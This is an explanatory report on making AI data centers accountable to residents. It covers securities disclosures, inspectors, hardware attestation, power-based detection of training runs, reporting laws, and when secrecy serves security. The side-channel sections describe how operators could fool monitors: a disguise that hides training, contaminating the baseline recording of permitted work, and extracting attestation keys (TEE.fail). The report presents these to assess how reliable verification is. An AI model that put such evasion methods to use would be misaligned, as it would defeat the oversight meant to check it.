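A company selling shares must describe its business to investors, who can sue if the description misleads them. This makes a prospectus more credible than a press release, but regulators do not vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. Auditors had checked Anthropic's annual accounts but not its results for the first nine months of 2026.

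A prospectus also leaves out much of what a resident might want to know. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) say in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that two gaps in Anthropic's filing matter most. More than 40% of the company's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing did not show how much Anthropic earned through each marketplace or how much it paid the three companies. As of early November, Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing from them.

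The other gap concerns tokens, the small pieces of text or data that a model processes. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, but it did not report how many tokens it processed for customers. It also did not report how much of its contracted computing capacity was delivered or in use. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that oil and gas producers must already report their output, average prices and average production costs using common definitions, and they want AI developers to do the same.

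Their aim is to protect investors, but token counts would also help outsiders check how a developer divides its computing. An analyst who knew how many tokens a developer had processed for customers could estimate how many chips that required and compare the result with the share of computing the developer says it uses for inference. The estimate would be rough because models differ greatly in how much computing each token needs, but it would still expose a developer that claimed to use most of its computing to serve customers while processing few tokens for them.

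Financial accounts are much less useful for understanding a single site. Forlini reports that Anthropic's leases under its Anthropic Direct plan will cost $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. A county official would need to know how much of that total is for the local campus.

### Inspectors who keep secrets

A developer could show an inspector some facts that are too sensitive to publish. Bank examiners, for example, read private loan files and report on the bank without naming its borrowers.

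An inspector checking the shares a developer reports could start with the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, which normally list each job, who started it and how many chips it used. The inspector would pick hours at random, add up the jobs running then and check the total against the campus's electricity use. A large difference might mean some jobs were missing from the records. The inspector would then ask engineers what a sample of the jobs were for, read the matching contracts and publish only whether the shares were roughly right.

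*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several checks for a future treaty. It borrows the idea of design information verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would compare a building with its plans to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. Security cameras, which data centers already have, could help show that nobody had moved or tampered with the chips or the monitoring equipment.

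Companies may accept some inspectors voluntarily. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to accept embedded outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but to take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. These evaluators mainly study whether models are dangerous, but they could verify a statement about computing use if their agreement gave them access to the job records.

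The public has to trust the inspector, as the argument over Fukushima's treated water showed. Even if the developer pays, an inspector chosen by the county will probably convince more people than one chosen by the developer. For classified work, the inspector would also need a security clearance and might be able to publish only a single total.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A computer can sometimes prove what software it is running, a process called attestation. Apple has used it on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that these servers use a person's data only to answer the request and do not keep it afterward. Because of attestation, users don't have to rely entirely on that promise.

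1. Apple records a digital fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log. It can add entries but cannot secretly alter old ones.
2. When a server starts, a security chip inside it measures the software and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If it finds no match, it doesn't send the data.
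4. Apple releases the software itself, so researchers can study what it does and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

Apple's approach combines an inspectable record with an independent check, without anyone having to visit the building. A frontier developer could use the same method to show, for example, that a service does not store customers' conversations. But attestation only covers the machines that take part. It cannot show that Apple has no other servers doing something else, or why a customer wanted an answer.

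The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. Someone with such a key could forge proof that a server was running approved software. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is a serious problem if the company being checked owns the data center.

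### Detecting training from the power supply

Researchers studying how countries might enforce a treaty on AI have tried to identify workloads without trusting the company's software, by measuring the electricity a chip draws, which changes with the type of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

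An operator could try to disguise training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises. A detector prepared for such tricks caught training at least 99% of the time for three of them, even though it had not seen the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise evaded the detector more often.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work an operator says it does and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognize training. Checking a developer's public statement would require a similar approach, since it also starts from a declaration. On a single chip running a small model, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, usually after about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

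The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which reveals the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor fails without any sign of a problem. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of normal work, or 90 seconds in about half an hour, hid one form of training completely. Inspectors could check the monitor by running some obvious training, but in this test it would have caught that and still missed the hidden kind.

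Putting a sensor on every chip is impractical at a campus with hundreds of thousands of them, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked what one meter for the whole facility could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's total power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because customers' requests arrive at random.

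In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight disguises that worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

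These numbers come from a mathematical model of a data center's power, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real campus. The meter must also take at least two readings a second, while an ordinary utility meter records a total every 15 minutes. The power swings can strain the grid, so operators have an innocent reason to install batteries that smooth them out, and those batteries might also hide the rhythm. The method detects any large load with a regular cycle, so some other kinds of computing could trigger a false detection.

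Other researchers look for evidence outside the data center. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) is about finding undeclared computing by monitoring power from the grid's side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data center over the internet, so that inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints.

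Counting the chips in each job is less promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as low, because an operator could split one large training run into many smaller jobs that look harmless.

All this research addresses whether a data center is training a powerful model, which treaty negotiators care about. Few residents in the disputes described earlier asked about that, and even a perfect power meter would not reveal who the customers were.

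### What companies must report now

European and American laws already require some reporting, but much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive, for data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yearly figures on energy, water, waste heat and renewable power, among others | A European database | Totals for countries and the EU; operators must also publish site figures, except trade secrets |
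| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Computing used for training, training time and energy consumption | The EU's AI Office, on request | A summary of the training data, but not these figures |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | Serious safety incidents and, from the largest developers, regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans and reports on new models, including restrictions on use |
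| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Safety plans |
| Texas's SB 6, for sites of at least 75 megawatts | Backup power, and any similar request for a connection elsewhere in the state | The electric utility | Little |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish how it divides its computing or which governments use it. The AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of workloads, but it covers the training of individual models rather than the work done at each site. A resident of a European town might therefore learn how much water a data center uses but not whether any models are trained there.

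California's law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, so the maximum penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more. The law also allows developers to redact what they publish, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those reasons permit. In the experiments with government documents, a similar explanation did not stop visible redactions from raising suspicion.

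States have also begun to collect data on power and water. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 12 state measures and found that 10 aimed to make data centers cover their own costs, through tools such as separate electricity rates and mandatory reporting. California's Assembly Bill 1577, as introduced, would require monthly reports to a state agency on energy, water, waste heat and on-site generation.

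### A yearly statement for a 500-megawatt campus

A hypothetical campus called Alder Creek can draw up to 500 megawatts. An operator owns the buildings and rents them all to one frontier developer. The two companies publish a joint statement each year, and this is the first.

| Line in the statement | Figure | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | One frontier developer, named | Yes, if the lease or a securities filing is public |
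| Peak power | 500 megawatts | Yes, from permits, the grid connection and cooling equipment |
| Electricity used | 3.3 terawatt-hours | Yes, if the utility can release its readings |
| Water used | 60 million gallons | Yes, if the utility can release its readings |
| AI chips installed | 170,000 | Roughly |
| Computing for customers' requests | 45% | No, without an inspector |
| Experiments | 30% | No, without an inspector |
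| Internal use | 13% | No, without an inspector |
| Final training runs | 12% | Partly, if a fast power meter can detect large runs |
| Safety research, included in the lines above | 4% | No, without an inspector and a definition |
| Government customers | 3% of customers' computing, including 1% for military and intelligence agencies | Contracts may be public, but not the share |
| Forbidden uses | A published list | The list, yes; compliance, mostly no |
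| Change of use | Not applicable in the first year | Only by comparison with later statements |

An outsider can estimate the number of chips with Epoch AI's formulas. Some of the 500 megawatts runs cooling and other non-computing equipment. For operators other than the giant cloud companies, Epoch AI assumes that the whole site's peak power is 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, which leaves 500 ÷ 1.4, or about 357 megawatts, for computing.

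Suppose the campus uses Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which each chip draws up to 1,200 watts. Memory, networking and other computing equipment raise this by a factor of 1.74, to about 2,090 watts per chip. Dividing 357 megawatts by 2,090 watts gives about 171,000 chips, close to the 170,000 in the statement. If more efficient cooling lowered the ratio to 1.2, the same campus could hold about 200,000 chips.

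The estimate is precise enough to expose a gross exaggeration, such as a claim of 300,000 of these chips, which would need about 630 megawatts, more than the entire campus can draw. But it could not show that a company claiming 170,000 chips had installed only 150,000. It also depends on knowing the type of chip, since newer chips do more work with the same power. Google's Omaha site has the equivalent of about 840 Nvidia H100 chips per megawatt of computing equipment. Alder Creek's newer chips would provide about 1,200, and the figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) imply a world average of around 1,500 at the start of the year, though those figures may count power differently.

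Outsiders could also check the operator's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or roughly $9.3 billion for Alder Creek. If the audited accounts of the company that owned the chips showed that it had spent only $4 billion on them, the gap would need explaining. The electricity figure is also plausible. Using 3.3 terawatt-hours in a year means an average draw of about 377 megawatts, or 75% of the peak, so most of the chips were probably busy.

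Outsiders can't use the electricity figure to confirm the shares of computing. Each percentage point represents about 1,700 chips and 5 megawatts. Military and intelligence customers, the use some residents would care about most, account for 1% of the 45% of computing that serves customers, or about 770 chips drawing a little over 2 megawatts. Outside measurements are least able to test this share, because daily weather changes could easily shift the campus's power use by more than that as cooling systems work harder on hot afternoons.

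An inspector could check the military line by comparing the developer's billing records with its job records, at least for customers who buy directly from the developer. Customers who reach the model through a cloud company would appear only in that company's records, so the developer should state whether the 1% includes them. This check would not establish whether those agencies kept to the list of forbidden uses, which even the developer may not know.

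The second year's statement would let outsiders see how use had changed, for example if customers' share of the computing fell from 45% to 20% and final training runs rose to 40%. A developer might avoid publishing evidence of such a change by describing the whole campus as "AI computing", which would stay accurate however the use changed. The county could prevent that by writing the categories into the permit and requiring advance notice before any share changed by more than ten percentage points.

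## Which disclosures would create security risks?

Saboteurs, spies and competitors, as well as neighbors, could read a yearly statement like Alder Creek's, and companies sometimes cite security when they decline to publish information. Some facts about a data center would make an attack easier, but most of the facts residents have asked for would add little to what an attacker can already find.

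### The possible harms

A saboteur could damage a building or its power supply. A thief could copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without the developer's safeguards. A hostile state could strike a data center in wartime because an army or an economy relies on it. A competitor could work out a company's plans, for instance by noticing that it had moved a third of its chips to a final training run.

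Saboteurs, thieves and competitors need different information. A saboteur has to know where the building is and what would damage it. A thief may never go near the building and would find an employee's password more useful than its location, while competitors want figures. A company that withholds a fact for "security" should therefore be able to name the harm it wants to prevent.

### Recent attacks

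In 2021 a US court sentenced a Texas man to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed the servers worked for the FBI and the CIA.

Opponents of AI have since damaged property in several places. Besides the acid-filled balloons in Amsterdam, Luccioni and LaCroix describe vandalism at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where the graffiti included "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Some attackers have targeted people. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". Days later, police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco.

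Iran carried out the most destructive attacks. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. In October, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examined whether fears about AI might motivate terrorist attacks.

Governments have responded mainly by treating data centers as infrastructure that needs protection. Britain designated them critical national infrastructure in 2024, alongside power and water. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where companies and agencies would share warnings about threats to AI systems. Gliha and Freeman reported that local police have also arrested residents at public meetings, but such an arrest is not evidence that someone planned an attack.

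None of these attackers seems to have needed a company's disclosure. The Amsterdam site was a construction project in plain view. Amazon does not publish the addresses of its data centers, but both the Texas man and whoever aimed the drones found them. The record can't prove that secrecy is useless, though, because it wouldn't include attacks that secrecy prevented.

### Commercial secrets and security secrets

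Developers' stated reasons for confidentiality are mostly commercial. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) reports a conference talk by Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. She said developers comparing sites want to hide the properties they are considering, their potential tenants, their financing and their engineering plans. Only the engineering plans would be of much use to a saboteur, and she described those as possible trade secrets. She also doubted that the secrecy works, because construction workers "tell the whole town".

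Commercial and security secrecy can be told apart by how long the reason for it lasts. Commercial reasons mostly expire, as the one about land prices does, but a security reason lasts as long as the equipment stays in place. If a developer cites security when it refuses to name a tenant, then announces the name in a press release after the vote, the developer was probably protecting a deal.

Companies can evidently manage with less secrecy than they used to demand. Saxena reports that Amazon said in October 2026 that it no longer used NDAs, and that OpenAI made a similar promise in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The promises do not always cover partners. Two confidentiality agreements that OpenAI's partners signed with a state agency still apply to its Wisconsin project.

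Some facts are sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. For example, competitors and foreign intelligence services might both want to know how much of a developer's computing goes to training. The NSA had some reason to hide its Utah data center's water use, but the same figure for a commercial data center mostly reveals how it cools its machines.

### Guidance on protecting AI facilities

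The best-known guidance on protecting AI models is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. They identified 38 ways attackers might steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. They thought the highest level would take at least five years to reach and would need help from national security agencies.

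"Securing AI Model Weights" mainly recommends keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, guarding against disloyal employees and hiring outside experts to test the defenses. A developer could follow all of this advice even if the building's address were public.

British government guidance on data centers also covers physical protection, including the site's perimeter, the halls that hold the computers, staff and suppliers. It addresses customers as well as owners, since customers rely on the owner's physical security. The US AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centers that would serve the military and intelligence agencies.

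Developers can also tell the public something about their security without weakening it. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it published a general description that included limits on how quickly data can leave the systems holding its model weights. Disclosing that such a limit exists doesn't help a thief much, though explaining exactly how it works might.

### RAND's three questions about public maps

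After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies removed maps and other geographic data from their websites, often in a hurry. Two government mapping agencies asked RAND whether the information really helped terrorists. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarize the method, which puts three questions to each source:

1. Is it useful to an attacker, either for choosing a target or for planning the attack?
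2. Is it unique, or could the attacker get the same information elsewhere, including by going to look?
3. What would the public gain and lose if the government restricted it?

RAND researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and examined the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and none contained essential information. The researchers rated only four datasets (0.6%) as medium in significance, based on how useful they were and how hard they would be to replace, and none as high.

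Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets since the attacks, including all four with a medium rating. The other 35 rated low or lower. If the ratings were right, only four of the 39 deserved a closer look, and the rest mattered little. But the ratings were rough, and the researchers could not open two of the four most significant datasets because they were password-protected.

One case study was the Houchin platform, an oil and gas platform 4.1 miles off the California coast. A federal website gave its location and the depth of the water, but so did nautical charts, the county government and a state registry, and a scuba diving magazine had published a picture. Because boats need the charts to avoid the platform, removing the federal page would have inconvenienced some people while adding almost no security.

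The researchers concluded that attackers could usually find enough information to choose a target, but not the detailed, up-to-date information on a site's interior, weak points and guards that they would need to plan an attack. Attackers can also change targets when information is scarce. Information that pointed out a little-known weak point in a larger network, such as a power grid, was less widely available.

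The study left out new information that attackers could create by combining many sources, although it acknowledged this possibility. A data center's yearly statement does some of that combining for them. The study is also more than 20 years old, and detailed satellite images are now much easier to get.

### Worst-case accidents in a reading room

The other precedent concerns chemical plants. Under the US Clean Air Act, companies that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan that describes their worst-case accident. The agency planned to post these scenarios online, but the FBI warned that terrorists could use them. A 1999 law restricted access to the scenarios and ordered the government to study both the danger of posting them and the benefits of public access.

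According to EPA and the Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), public access to chemical plants' accident scenarios would encourage companies to prevent accidents, but an online database of them would raise the risk of deliberate chemical releases. The government therefore put the scenarios in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Anyone with photo identification could read about up to ten plants a month, plus any that might affect the area where they lived or worked. Visitors could take notes by hand but not make copies.

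The government also set up an online tool where parents could enter their child's school and learn whether an accident might reach it, but not what the accident was. They could then ask officials which plant was involved and read its scenario on paper. Officials favored this approach partly because their study had found that people respond more to information that someone has already interpreted for them.

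Almost nobody uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* counts 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year, while more than 11,000 plants were submitting plans. Several state and local agencies that EPA contacted for an earlier review had recorded no visits. EPA attributes some of the low use to a public website with information from the plans, but the worst-case scenarios are available only in the reading rooms or from companies that choose to share them.

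EPA also acknowledges in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that even large states have few of the reading rooms, and that the rooms are generally not close to the communities at risk. The public still has a legal right to read the scenarios, but few people now use it. A data center operator that offered to show documents by appointment in another city could expect few readers too.

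The argument over the less sensitive parts of the plans continues. In 2017 EPA required companies to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, arguing that facts already public could reveal a plant's vulnerabilities if gathered in one place. In 2024 it restored access for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, and launched an online tool with a map. It took the tool offline in April 2025. In February 2026 it proposed a version that had no map and could be searched only by county or plant name.

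In the same proposal, EPA said it knew of no new data linking the publication of such information to crime. It cited research that found no terrorist attacks on processing plants in North America since the 1970s. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, object that EPA still relies on a Justice Department report from 2000. They wrote for a network that campaigns for communities' right to know, and they cite a count of 213 dangerous chemical incidents in 2025, 66 of them at plants covered by the program.

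Accidents are much more common than attacks, so neighbors' need for information is more certain than the need for secrecy. But a single successful attack could be worse than many accidents. The lack of attacks might mean that secrecy works or that few people were trying. A data center holds far less toxic material than a chemical plant, which weakens the security case for secrecy about its surroundings.

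### Sorting the facts about a data center

The table applies RAND's three questions to facts that a developer or operator could disclose. The answers are judgments and might differ for an unusual site, such as one that does mostly classified work.

| Fact | Useful to an attacker? | Available elsewhere? | Valuable to the public? | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, owner and main tenant | A little, for choosing a target | Usually, from deeds, permits and news reports | Very | Public |
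| Total power and water | Very little | Often, from permits and utilities | Very | Public |
| Shares of computing by purpose | Hardly, but useful to competitors | No | Fairly | Public, rounded and delayed |
| Customers by category | Possibly, as a motive | Partly, from government contracts | Very | Public |
| Which military or intelligence agency uses which site | Yes, especially to a hostile state | Rarely | Fairly | Officials with clearance |
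| Building layout, including power and cooling | Yes, for planning an attack | Only the exterior | Mostly to fire crews | Officials only |
| Where models are stored and how the defenses work | Yes | No | Very little | Never released |

The easiest cases are basic facts about the facility, which fail RAND's second question because attackers can get them elsewhere. It is hardly possible to hide a 500-megawatt campus when trucks arrive daily and the permits are public. Most residents in the disputes also wanted these facts. Knowing the total power would do little to help an attacker cut it off, but a drawing of the cables the building depends on could help a great deal. Fire crews need that drawing, so sharing the layout only with officials is better than keeping it completely secret.

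Disclosing customers by category is the hardest case. The Texas man chose his target partly because of who he thought used it, so disclosing that intelligence agencies are customers could conceivably attract someone like him. But no company had told him who used it. Operators cannot prevent people from guessing, and the guesses may be more provocative than the truth. Publishing "1% military and intelligence" would answer the question many residents are asking without identifying an agency or a building.

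Disclosing how a developer divides its computing among uses poses a commercial risk more than a security one. RAND designed its questions with terrorists in mind, so they are a poor guide to commercial harm. A saboteur gains nothing from learning that experiments use 30% of the chips, but a competitor might, particularly if the figure is recent. The developer can legitimately round or delay the figures, but it should say that it is doing so for commercial reasons.

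Only the last row needs complete secrecy, because publishing that information would help a thief decide where to concentrate. Someone could object that residents have a right to know if their town hosts a model that a foreign power would want to destroy, and Ypsilanti Township's attorney made a similar argument about nuclear weapons research. But the township's emergency planners could learn how serious a threat to prepare for without learning which machines hold the weights.

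### What satellites have changed

A good deal of evidence supports the view that keeping campus locations secret is pointless. Epoch AI already finds and measures campuses from satellite images, and a state considering an attack can do the same, because foreign governments have better satellites than Epoch can rent.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that not every attacker is a state. Someone with a grudge may not be willing to compare satellite photographs with air permits, and a free national map would save them the effort. EPA made this argument in 2019 about gathering public facts in one place. British authorities have taken both sides of a similar argument about phone masts. Epoch AI's list also omits a large share of the world's AI computing capacity, so some sites are still fairly obscure.

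How well secrecy protects a site depends on who the attacker is and what is being kept secret. Secrecy does almost nothing to hide a large site from a state, a little to hide it from a stranger with a grudge, and nothing to hide it from neighbors, who drive past it. An operator therefore gives away very little by telling a town about the campus on its edge, but a searchable database of every site in the country deserves more caution. Satellites cannot see building interiors, records of computing jobs or model weights, so they have not made these any harder to keep secret.

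### Ranges, delays, totals and inspectors

RAND suggested alternatives to withholding a dataset completely, such as removing its most sensitive details, publishing them less precisely or later, and checking who is requesting the data. Each would still limit public access in some way.

Reporting ranges hides precise figures. But if a developer reports that military customers use "less than 10%" of the computing it provides to customers, their share could rise from 1% to 9% without changing the statement. Narrower ranges, such as under 1%, 1% to 3% and 3% to 10%, would reveal more of that change and still give competitors little useful information.

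Publishing figures late makes them less useful to competitors and to anyone planning an attack around current activity, but also to residents. If a developer publishes each year's figures six months after the year ends, residents could wait 18 months to learn about a change made in January. The developer could avoid this by announcing any new category of use immediately and publishing each category's exact share later.

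Totals across sites hide which site does sensitive work, and that may be what its neighbors want to know. Suppose a developer runs eight equally large campuses and reports that government work takes up 3% of all its computing. Any one campus might do none of that work or all of it. If one campus did all of it, government work would take up 24% of that campus's computing.

Using outside inspectors keeps the exact figures private, but inspectors cost money and residents have to trust them. An inspector's report would be easier to trust if it stated which categories of information the inspector saw and whether the company refused to show any.

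All of these methods hold something back, and visible withholding can raise suspicion, as it did in the redaction experiments. But partial disclosure did no worse in those experiments than publishing nothing, so an operator has little reason to stay silent for fear of looking worse. It could also borrow the idea behind the chemical plant tool and answer residents' questions directly, for example by letting them enter an address and see how much generator noise would reach it. The operator would then not have to black out anything on a site plan.

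Disclosing information only to officials can look exactly like the NDAs that angered residents in Wisconsin and Louisiana. A fire chief who has read the building plans but may not discuss them is in much the same position as a councilmember who has signed an NDA with a shell company. The county can show the difference by publishing the confidentiality agreement, with a list of the documents it covers, the harm each restriction is meant to prevent and the review date.
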